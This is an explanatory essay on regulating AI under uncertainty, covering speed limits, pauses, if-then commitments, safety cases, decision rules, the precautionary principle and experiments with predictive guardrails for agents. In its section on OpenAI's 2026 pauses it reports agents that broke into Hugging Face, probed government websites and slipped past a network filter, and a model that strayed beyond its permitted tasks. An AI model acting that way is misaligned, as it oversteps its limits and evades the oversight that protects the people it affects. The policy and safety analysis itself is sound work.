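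In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together. Scaling up a technology reveals some of its dangers, the passage of time reveals more, and the scaling cannot be reversed. The developer may know more than the regulator and may care less about the harm. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology can grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A developer that stays below the cap does so for its own reasons, typically in case bad news arrives later, and that caution also protects society. Under some further assumptions, the cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proof supports the form of the policy, but setting the cap still requires estimates of benefits and harms.

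### How productive a pause has to be

Time can also produce better protection. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies how much protection each month adds. Gan starts from two promises in proposals to slow AI down. The first is to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, which AI Futures Project suggests setting at 1 per cent per company. The second is to limit the delay, because a rival would need only about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

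Gan's scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk that people irreversibly lose control. Without new protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The two promises leave 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it needs more than 34 months, and the regulator must break one of the promises.

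The order of work matters too. In Gan's scenario, the developer does safety research first and then follows the original development path. Computing power quadruples each year, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers to keep to that path, instead of half. It can use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity at which the developer can keep both promises this way, the risk of catastrophe is still 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. At the productivity Gan assumes, the developer can instead spend 7.5 months on safety first, and customers lose only 4.1 per cent.

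The inputs are AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator who promises both a risk ceiling and a short delay is relying on a guess about that productivity. Gan also points out that a pause removes only the danger of building stronger models, while the models already in use remain dangerous.

### Commitments that wait for a trigger

An if-then commitment lets a developer decide on a safeguard now but pay for it later. Suppose a dangerous ability has a 30 per cent chance of appearing and doing 100 units of harm, and a safeguard costing 20 units would prevent all of it. Building the safeguard now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. Promising to build it if a warning sign appears is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24, because the developer pays only if the safeguard is needed.

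A promise to act once a warning appears works only if the warning leaves enough time to respond before the danger arrives. Suppose the warning is equally likely to come at any time in the year before the danger. If the response takes three months, it has a one-in-four chance of being late.

| Plan | Dangers missed | False alarms when there is no danger | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the safeguard now | 0 | – | 10 |
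| Perfect trigger | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Response takes three months | 25% | 0 | 18 |
| Six months of argument, then a three-month response | 75% | 0 | 6 |
| Oversensitive trigger | 5% | 90% | 10.2 |

A vague trigger makes managers more likely to argue over whether the warning is genuine. If they argue for six months, the commitment becomes inadequate and is worse than building the safeguard at the start. Preparing in advance is a better use of money. If spending an extra 2 units now would cut the response time to one month, only one danger in twelve would slip through and the plan would be worth 20.

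An oversensitive trigger causes the opposite failure. The developer ends up building the safeguard nearly every time, so using the trigger is barely better than building the safeguard now. If the probability of the danger were 10 per cent instead of 30, that trigger would be excessive, with a value of −8.6, while a perfect trigger would still have a value of 8. Anthropic and OpenAI chose a sensitive trigger for their biology safeguards in 2025.

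Waiting for a trigger suits moderate harms better than extreme ones. If the harm in the example were 1,000 instead of 100, the trigger would have to detect more than 95 per cent of dangers to be better than building the safeguard immediately. Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge also suggests that a developer may break a promise if keeping it would be very damaging once the trigger is met.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

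OpenAI paused several kinds of work in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, and that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had also paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date when the company's largest planned training run could start.

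| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Training of its latest models for deployment | The July breach | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The July breach | Until 28 August |
| Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent's escape on 20 September, by one account | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
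| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests | Shelved, according to a report on 28 September |

The August training pauses came after another company, Hugging Face, had been harmed. They were too late to protect it but may have been in time to prevent something worse. The pause on Astra is closer to what the designers of if-then commitments intended, because OpenAI acted on an ability the model might have, before anyone outside OpenAI had used the model.

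Accounts differ on what triggered OpenAI's pause in September. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, says that an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and had announced the wider pause by 25 September. The Associated Press instead links the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI responded within five days if the first account is right, but took weeks or months if the second is. Outsiders can't judge whether a trigger works unless they know what it was.

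The cost is also hard to estimate, because outsiders can't see what OpenAI would otherwise have trained. The August pauses did not delay its main product for long, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it could start its largest run. If a two-week pause delays a model that would bring in $10 billion a year (an invented figure), it costs about $0.4 billion in sales, or more if customers leave for a rival. The September pause could cost far more, because it covered more work and its length depended on finishing repairs.

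The summer's investigations taught OpenAI how its agents had cooperated and where its monitoring had gaps. Two weeks of general safety research would have achieved much less. Gan's figures imply that it would cut the danger of later models by only about 10 per cent, even if all computing power went to safety. A short pause is useful for repairing specific faults. The repairs were evidently incomplete, because the agent got past the filter only 23 days after OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run. A restart condition based on safeguards therefore seems better than one based on time, provided someone checks that OpenAI has met it.

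OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra best fits the logic of option value. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI can still release the model later, but it could not have undone any damage the agent did on customers' computers. It also found the problem before release. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra while they waited, so they lost only the improvement between versions.

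### How much evidence a rule should need

The debate over timing has become one over "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024 a group of academics including Rishi Bommasani, who later led the California report, called for policy to rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is irreplaceable but warn that too high a standard of evidence leads people to systematically neglect some risks, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that they can measure or that have happened before. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

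The 2025 California report is closer to this view than its emphasis on evidence might suggest. Bommasani and colleagues count not only observed harm as evidence but also modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strong such evidence must be before a government imposes a burden.

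Whether to demand observed harm before acting should depend on how much of the harm comes at once. In the trigger example, suppose the developer builds the safeguard only after a first incident. If that incident does 10 of the 100 units of harm, waiting is worth 0.3 × (90 − 20) = 21, which is better than building the safeguard now. If it does 60, waiting is worth only 6, which is worse. The two options are equal when the first incident does about 47. Demanding observed harm is therefore reasonable for scams, which do their harm in many small cases, and reckless for anything that might do most of its damage at once.

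Casper and colleagues propose that governments first adopt rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for them, such as registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. Such rules are easier to justify than limits on development because they cost little, are mostly reversible and let governments learn while they wait. But the reports help governments make later decisions only if officials have the staff to read them and the power to act on them.

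Opponents of early regulation reasonably object that if a lack of evidence counts as a reason to regulate, no finding could ever count against regulation. Rules that produce evidence avoid this problem if legislators say beforehand which results would lead them to tighten the rules and which to let them lapse.

### Making developers show safety first

Under a stricter approach, regulators would hold back a system when the evidence is inconclusive, rather than allow it until someone shows that it is dangerous. Before the system could be released, its developer would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues,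 2024) proposes them for the most capable AI models.

The threshold for "safe enough" has to depend on the possible damage. In Gans's example, use is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below $b/d$. The table assumes an initial probability of 0.4 and shows what share of harms a test would have to catch for a clean result to lower the probability below $b/d$.

| Damage, with a benefit of 1 | Highest acceptable probability of harm | Share of harms the test must catch |
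|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 83% |
| 100 | 1% | 98.5% |

For severe harms, then, passing a test will rarely be enough by itself. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could combine:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Outside controls would stop it if it tried.
- It is trustworthy, so it would not try even though it could.
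- Credible AI advisers judge that it is safe (an argument for systems that humans can no longer assess themselves).

In September 2026, OpenAI would have struggled to make this case for GPT-6.1 Astra. The first argument would have been very hard to defend because the earlier Astra already had critical hacking ability. An agent had just got past a network filter, which weakened the second argument, and the model had failed to stay within its permissions, which weakened the third. A regulator who required a safety case would probably have reached the same decision as OpenAI, and that decision would not have depended on the company's willingness to give up the release.

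The main objection is that it may be impossible to show that a new technology is safe, so the requirement would act as a ban without anyone having to vote for one. This is a serious risk if regulators demand near-certainty for every system. In Gans's reversible example, a requirement to show that the probability of harm is below one third would block a technology whose use is worth 0.34. It would also prevent anyone from gathering the only evidence that could have shown the technology met the requirement. A regulator could avoid this by accepting safety cases for small reversible trials and raising the standard at each stage of release.

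Safety cases can also fail because they are too easy to make. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a completed safety case. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the faults behind the fire. An AI developer that writes its own safety case is similarly tempted to assume its system is safe, and has a stronger commercial motive to do so. Someone outside the company therefore needs the access and skill to look for what the case omits.

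## Decision rules when probabilities are unreliable

A regulator reading a safety case has to judge how probable harm is, and for a new AI hazard that estimate may be little better than a guess. Decision theorists have devised rules that don't need probabilities. These rules compare options using only how bad the outcome of each would be in each possible situation.

### Three rules and five options

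In the release example, the developer may face hazard A, hazard B or neither. The table shows the total loss from each option in each situation, which is the option's cost plus any remaining harm. Guarding against both hazards, for instance, leads to a loss of 76 if B appears, because the guards cost 16 and fail to prevent a fifth of B's 300 units of harm, or 60.

| Option | Neither hazard | A appears | B appears | Worst cost | Largest regret | Expected cost |
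|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 245 | 50 |
| Guard A | 8 | 28 | 308 | 308 | 253 | 42 |
| Guard B | 8 | 108 | 68 | 108 | 80 | 34 |
| Guard both | 16 | 36 | 76 | 76 | 21 | 26 |
| Delay | 40 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 40 | 42.5 |

A developer following the worst-case rule chooses delay, because its worst cost is the lowest. The minimax regret rule instead selects the option whose largest regret is lowest. A developer who delays and meets neither hazard has a regret of 40, the full cost of delay in that case. One who guards against both hazards and meets B has a regret of 21, because delay would have cost 55. Minimax regret therefore leads to guarding against both, as minimising expected cost does.

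The rules differ in how large a loss from delay a developer should accept. Delay is the best choice if that loss is below 23.5 units under expected cost, below 30.5 under minimax regret and below 61 under the worst-case rule. The worst-case limit would still be 61 if each hazard had a probability of one in a million, even though delay would then prevent only about 0.0004 units of expected harm.

A weakness of minimax regret is that whoever draws up the list of options can change the decision by adding one that nobody would choose. Suppose an engineer offers a repair that costs 30, removes all the harm from B, does nothing about A and can't be combined with the guards. The repair is a poor choice because the developer would face a cost of 130 if A appeared. But adding it to the list raises the regret from guarding both to 46 if B appears, while the largest regret from delay is still 40. The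 developer should now delay, although nothing about delay or the guards has changed.

### How precise the probabilities have to be

A developer should check how accurate probabilities need to be before giving up on them. In the release example, A is twice as likely as B. A developer who misjudges both probabilities by the same factor still buys both guards if the estimates are between half and 3.2 times the right values, which means any combined probability from 15 to 96 per cent. Two people who put the combined danger at 20 and 90 per cent should therefore buy the same guards, even though they disagree profoundly about AI.

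The range depends on the relative likelihood of the two hazards:

| Relative likelihood | Combined probability at which guarding both is best |
|---|---|
| A five times as likely as B | 20% to 100% |
| A twice as likely | 15% to 96% |
| Equally likely | 20% to 80% |
| B twice as likely as A | 30% to 69% |

A developer who couldn't choose between these four rows would still know to guard both whenever the combined probability is between 30 and 69 per cent.

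*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving worst cases extra attention. One is ambiguity aversion, where people who can't assign sharp probabilities decide as if the true ones were unfavourable. If A's probability is somewhere between 0.12 and 0.3, and B's between 0.05 and 0.2, an ambiguity-averse developer would plan for 0.3 and 0.2. Guarding both then has an expected cost of 34, compared with 44.5 for delay, so the developer still guards both. If the top of A's range stays at 0.3, delay becomes the better choice only when the top of B's range is above about 0.43. The worst-case rule treats every probability as if it could be anywhere from zero to one, which assumes far more ignorance than most planners have.

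The other reason is risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known, as a family does when it pays more to insure its house than its expected loss. Better evidence would narrow the probability ranges and so weaken the case from ambiguity, but it wouldn't change the mind of someone who can't bear a large loss.

### A hazard missing from the list

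Now suppose the planner has never thought of B, and so sees only the columns for neither hazard and for A.

| Option | Expected cost | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 100 | 72 |
| Guard A | 12 | 28 | 8 |
| Guard B | 28 | 108 | 80 |
| Guard both | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| Delay | 41 | 45 | 40 |

All three rules lead to guarding A alone when applied to the incomplete list, so changing the rule does not correct for what the list leaves out. On the full list, that option has the highest worst-case loss and the highest regret of the five. A planner who adopts the worst-case rule to be safe therefore ends up with the option that is most dangerous in the worst case.

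A planner who suspects that the list of hazards is incomplete can add an entry for "something else". Suppose this unknown hazard would do 300 units of harm and only delay would reduce it, by 95 per cent. The planner would then choose delay under both the worst-case rule and minimax regret. Minimising expected cost would also lead to delay if the planner gives the entry a probability above about 10 per cent. But the planner has to invent the 300, and could justify almost any precaution by inventing a larger number.

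Adding a situation to the list can also make the worst-case rule favor less caution. Suppose the original list gains a situation in which delay allows a careless rival to release first and cause 300 units of harm. The largest possible loss from delay rises to 340 units, and the rule now favors guarding both. Someone who thinks this situation is far-fetched can't give it less weight, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

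### The precautionary principle

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats such principles partly as rules for rational choice under uncertainty or ignorance. Weak and strong forms of these principles also have a long history in environmental law.

The 1992 Rio Declaration states a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists issued in 1998, states a strong version. It calls for precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes a still stronger conference declaration that is close to the worst-case rule.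 Under it, even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes four versions, which would lead to different decisions in the release example:

- Non-preclusion: uncertainty doesn't prevent regulators from acting. All five options remain open.
- Margin of safety: regulators keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The developer might release the model to a few users.
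- Best available technology: the developer must use the best safeguards available unless it can show that there is no appreciable risk. It would need at least both guards.
- Prohibition: regulators ban the activity unless the developer can show that there is no appreciable risk. The developer would have to delay.

Sunstein regards the weak form of the precautionary principle as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming without being sure it was a problem. He rejects the strong form because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, slow approval protects patients from badly tested drugs but keeps good drugs from people who need them, and a ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

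In Sunstein's example, a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives a year, which is roughly $2 million to $40 million per life saved. The $10 million per life that agencies now use falls within that range. The stricter limit might also have made public water so expensive that some people switched to private wells containing more arsenic. A principle that forbids any possible harm to health would therefore forbid both the stricter limit and the looser one. Similarly, releasing an AI model might help a criminal, while withholding it might delay a medical discovery.

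Sunstein argues that the strong principle seems to many people to give direction only because they see some of the risks and miss others. They feel losses more than gains they never received, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to trust nature more than new technology. They may also neglect how improbable a danger is, or overlook a rule's indirect effects.

Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong form is meant to shift the burden of proof, so that companies study the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt. He adds that it does not demand the removal of all risk or ignore trade-offs. This fits the distinction in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent? (2017)* between a rule for choosing an action and a requirement on how people make the choice. Sunstein's objection is strongest against a rule for choosing,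 and weaker against a requirement to produce evidence first, which a developer can satisfy.

Putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change favours whatever exists already. A developer would have to prove a new model safe before releasing it, and a government might have to prove that it is safe to withdraw a model hospitals already use. Legislators still have to decide who carries the burden and how much proof is enough, and those decisions determine how cautious the policy is.

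### When worst-case reasoning is reasonable

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle. He borrowed three conditions from John Rawls, who had used worst-case reasoning in his theory of justice, and added a fourth. Worst-case reasoning is reasonable when:

- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about doing better than the worst outcome of the cautious option;
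- the other options have outcomes they could not accept;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic.

Delay doesn't meet these conditions in the release example, even if nobody trusts the probabilities. If neither hazard appears, guarding both costs 24 less than delay, a difference the developer and its customers may well care about. At worst, guarding both costs 76 and delay costs 55, and anyone who can bear a cost of 55 can probably bear 76.

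Suppose instead that hazard B would do 3,000 units of harm but has an estimated probability of only 1 per cent. Its expected harm is still 30, so the expected cost of every option is unchanged and guarding both still has the lowest. But the worst cost of guarding both is now 616, compared with 190 for delay. If society could recover from a loss of 190 but not from one of 616, and nobody has much confidence in the 1 per cent, Gardiner's conditions support delay.

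The argument also fails if the harm is much larger. If the harm were 3 million units, delay would still leave 150,000. None of the options would then have an acceptable worst outcome, and the developer would need to look for a better option.

Critics question whether the conditions often hold. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* identifies indifference to gains above the minimum as one of the special psychological assumptions Rawls needs. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since a patient waiting for a treatment that AI might help develop cares a great deal about gains. The condition that outcomes be realistic is also a problem, because deciding which outcomes are realistic requires at least a rough judgment of probability. *There is no core to precaution* argues that Gardiner's principle fails to match our intuitions even in the central environmental cases, and that no single rule can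 capture precaution.

Gardiner's conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a formula. A planner who wants to act on the worst case should be able to name the unacceptable outcome and show that the cautious option avoids it.

### The dispute over early AI regulation

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They are responding to the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thinks the case against regulating AI for that risk now is overwhelming. In the passages they quote, McGinnis says AI's substantial benefits are certain, while there is no consensus that the existential risk is real. He would postpone regulation until regulators know more.

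Druzin and colleagues make two main replies. The Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, meaning those that reach a goal at the lowest cost, and they distinguish this from weighing all costs against all benefits. They also point out that critics of AI regulation who rely on Sunstein overlook his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities.

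Their reply counters the claim that uncertainty is itself a reason to wait. A certain gain of 5 is not worth a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. McGinnis's advice also assumes that regulators will learn what they need before the harm occurs, which is the central gamble in the evidence dilemma.

But cost-effectiveness analysis can't determine how much protection to buy. In the release example, the cheapest way to remove 80 per cent of the expected harm is to buy both guards for 16, and the cheapest way to remove 90 per cent is to delay, at a cost of 40. The choice between them depends on the target, and setting a target still requires comparing costs with benefits.

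McGinnis's case is stronger against the most demanding proposal from Druzin and colleagues, which would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their possible adverse effects, including any existential threat. This is Stewart's prohibition version of the precautionary principle, and few technologies could meet its standard. Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice, in its 2010 ruling on a dispute over pulp mills, declined to interpret a precautionary approach as reversing that burden.

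Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, expresses doubt that the precautionary principle can settle the matter, because experts disagree too much about the dangers and the benefits. It still recommends acting before damage occurs, which is about the most that the weak form of the principle supports.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 2000s, is a method for finding actions that would work tolerably well across hundreds of plausible futures. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts it with "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials first agree on a forecast and then choose the best response. If they can't agree, they do nothing, and if they agree on a wrong forecast, the plan fails.

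The release example shows the steps on a small scale. The planner first lists what is uncertain and combines the possible values into scenarios. The probability of A could be 5, 20 or 50 per cent, that of B could be 2, 10 or 40 per cent, and the guards could stop either 80 or 40 per cent of the harm, which gives 18 scenarios.

Next the planner calculates each option's expected cost in every scenario, and counts an option as acceptable in a scenario if its expected cost is within 10 units of the lowest there.

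| Option | Acceptable with strong guards (of 9) | Acceptable with weak guards (of 9) | Total (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Guard A | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Guard B | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Guard both | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Delay | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The planner then looks for what the failures have in common. Guarding against both hazards fails in five scenarios, all with weak guards. In four of them, the expected harm without protection is at least 80 units, and the developer should have delayed. In the fifth, both hazards are so unlikely that the developer should have done nothing. Uncertainty about the guards matters much more than uncertainty about the hazards.

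Finally, the planner chooses signposts, observable signs that the plan is heading for one of its failures, and decides in advance what to do if they appear. Here the developer could plan to guard both but delay instead if tests show the guards are weak and other evidence points to at least 80 units of expected harm. This plan is acceptable in 17 of the 18 scenarios, provided the developer learns both facts before paying for the guards.

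Guarding both is acceptable in 13 of the 18 scenarios, but that doesn't mean it has a 72 per cent chance of being acceptable. Half of the scenarios have weak guards only because the planner gave each guard strength the same number of scenarios. The result also depends on which hazards the planner lists. If the planner leaves out B, six scenarios remain, and guarding A alone is acceptable in all of them.

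Mengesha finds some of these steps in AI companies' safety policies, which set triggers for stronger safeguards. But the triggers are mostly internal and deal with one type of hazard at a time. They don't cover, for example, a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state how they would respond to set scenarios, so they could find gaps and conflicts before a crisis.

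Governments have a similar problem with signposts. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examine four prominent sets of AI rules and find that all can change, but none specifies what information would prompt a change. For instance, it is unclear what evidence would lead the EU to add a use of AI to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues say this is not necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency. That is a fair defence of flexible rules, but officials can always find a reason to wait if they haven't named any signposts.

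### A pilot with government capabilities

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot study that applies these ideas to government preparations for AI crises. They list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that customers are already using. For each crisis scenario, raters ask whether each capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

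Mengesha and colleagues then rank the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one passes a given rule:

| Rule | What a capability must do to pass |
|---|---|
| No regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at no cost beyond money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, and have no substitute |
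| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

Most of the rules rank the measures in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. The decisive-only rule gives a different order because coordination helps in many crises but seldom ends one. Mobilising institutions passes this rule in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model passes in 32 per cent, the highest share.

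If most decision rules do agree, a government could begin preparing before deciding how cautious to be. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps are cheap and would be sensible even without the pilot.

The pilot itself shows very little. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and made the ratings itself instead of asking a panel of outside experts. Rating the other 52 could change the order completely. Only seven scenarios threaten human existence, so the worst-case ranking rests on especially little evidence. Mengesha and colleagues say they are not strongly committed to the specific ranking.

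The rules also agree partly because they share criteria. Anything that passes "do no harm" in a scenario also passes "no regret", and anything that passes "worst case" also passes "load-bearing". Four of the five rules require only partial effectiveness, and only the fifth, which requires more, gives a different order. A harder test would compare rules that share fewer criteria.

Two other results would matter if a larger study confirmed them. The team judged that governments generally could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities during a crisis. In some scenarios where people lose control of AI, up to 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government with most of them might still fail. Preparing only some of the capabilities could be both excessive and inadequate, like a flood wall built a metre too low.

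The method avoids forecasts by not weighting the scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios then acts as a hidden weighting. It also lacks triggers for when a government should start to build a capability, which a full robust plan would need.

### What each rule does to each failure

The table applies to planners who follow each rule correctly. "Strong precaution" means banning an activity until its developer shows that it is safe.

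| Rule | Excessive measures | Mistargeted measures | Inadequate measures | Omitted hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Prevents them if the probabilities are roughly right | Prevents them among listed hazards if the relative probabilities are roughly right | Permits them if the probabilities are too low | Permits them, because the hazard counts as impossible |
| Worst case | Makes them worse, because very unlikely hazards count in full | Permits them, because effort follows the largest listed loss | Prevents them for listed hazards if a strong option exists | Permits them |
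| Minimax regret | Limits them, because wasted spending counts as regret | Permits them if someone skews the list of options | Limits them, because avoidable harm counts as regret | Permits them |
| Weak precaution | Limits them if "cost-effective" has a clear target | Permits them | Prevents those that come from waiting for certainty | Permits them until someone suspects the hazard |
| Strong precaution | Makes them worse | Makes them worse if people turn to an untested substitute | Prevents them for the banned activity | Limits them by accident, because a ban also stops the activity's unknown harms |
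| Robust decision making | Limits them if some scenarios are mild | Limits them by showing where a plan fails | Limits them if someone watches the signposts and acts | Permits them unless the search for scenarios uncovers the hazard |

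## Experiments on AI agents that check for danger before acting

Precautions for AI agents are easier to test than decision rules for public policy. A government usually faces each crisis only once, but researchers can run the same kind of AI task thousands of times, with and without the precaution, and count what goes wrong.

In a typical set-up, an agent proposes an action, and a second AI model forecasts its consequences before the action takes effect. For example, if an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's names, the second model might predict that this would break a privacy rule. The prediction can go to the agent as advice, or to a gate that blocks the action until the agent proposes something safer.

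All three failures can occur on the small scale of an AI agent's checks before acting. Excess shows up as blocked work and wasted computing, mistargeting as a change in behaviour unrelated to the forecast danger, and inadequacy as missed dangers and violations after a correct forecast.

Most of these studies are recent preprints, and nearly all of the tasks are simulated. None of the experiments tests a public policy, and a simulated kitchen doesn't react to a precaution as companies and attackers do. The experiments can show how a precaution fails, but not how often governments make the same mistakes.

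### Advice and binding checks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents in three settings. In one, the agent acted without a predictor. In the advisory setting, it could consult a predictor but didn't have to follow the answer. In the binding setting, a gate checked each eligible action, blocked it if the predicted risk was too high, and then checked whatever the agent proposed instead. The agent and the predictor normally used the same model.

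Four models worked as agents in two simulated environments. In one, HarnessAudit, agents do digital office work, such as filing reports and handling complaints. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent breaks rules about tools, data or the sharing of information. A separate score measures task completion and includes partial credit.

| Agent model | Safety: no predictor | Safety: advice | Safety: binding | Completion: no predictor | Completion: advice | Completion: binding |
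|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding checks made all four models safer in this experiment, but the loss in completion varied. GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.78 points of safety and lost 4.66 points of completion, while Qwen gained 8.29 and lost only 1.22. Advice was less useful, lowering Qwen's safety score by 3.41 points and GLM's by 1.87.

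Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Qwen ran without a predictor in three separate comparisons and scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so GLM's fall of 1.87 points is weak evidence of a real effect. Qwen's fall is more convincing because its score also fell by 5.9 and 4.8 points with two other predictors.

The second environment, IS-Bench, simulates household chores such as cleaning an electric fan. A run counts as a confirmed safe success if the agent finishes the task and passes the safety checks. Binding checks raised the share of such runs from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent for Gemini, but lowered it by between 0.6 and 7.1 percentage points for the other three models. These results are also noisy. When Terra could ask for advice on household tasks, it never did, yet its share of safe successes fell from 27.5 to 22.0 per cent. Either being offered a predictor changed its behaviour, or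 its results vary that much between sets of runs.

Binding checks also used far more computing. The models processed 6.31 times as many tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) per office task as without a predictor, and 3.15 times as many per household task. For three of the four models, the extra computing on household tasks did not increase confirmed safe success, which is the clearest sign of excess in the study. Whether the checks were excessive on office tasks depends on how much harm the prevented violations would have done. To be worthwhile, the checks would have to prevent much more harm than Anthropic's newer chat filters, which add only about 1 per cent to computing.

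The predictor's advice often changed what agents did without making it safer. In the office tasks, agents consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 per cent of runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten of the consultations that Zhao and colleagues traced, but the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe was only 0 to 20 per cent. Terra's safety score rose by 2.61 points in this setting, but its rate was zero, so the record does not show that it used a forecast to correct an unsafe action.

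### How much danger the forecasts catch

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models purely as predictors, using recorded runs in which each action was already labelled for risk. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well the models caught danger, because most actions are harmless and a predictor can be right nearly all the time while missing most risks. For example, if 5 of every 100 actions are risky, a predictor that catches one of them and raises no false alarms is 96 per cent accurate but misses 80 per cent of the risks.

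Some highly accurate models missed many risks, while some less accurate ones detected risks more consistently. A developer who chose a predictor by accuracy could therefore be relying on the wrong indicator, much as a regulator can be when using training compute.

The predictors had to judge the current action and up to five later ones in the office tasks, or up to two later ones in the household tasks. For several models, the share of risks caught fell sharply after the current action, even though accuracy stayed fairly steady. Some models recovered at later steps. Part of the decline is probably unavoidable, because a predictor has to predict both what the agent will do next and whether that will be dangerous.

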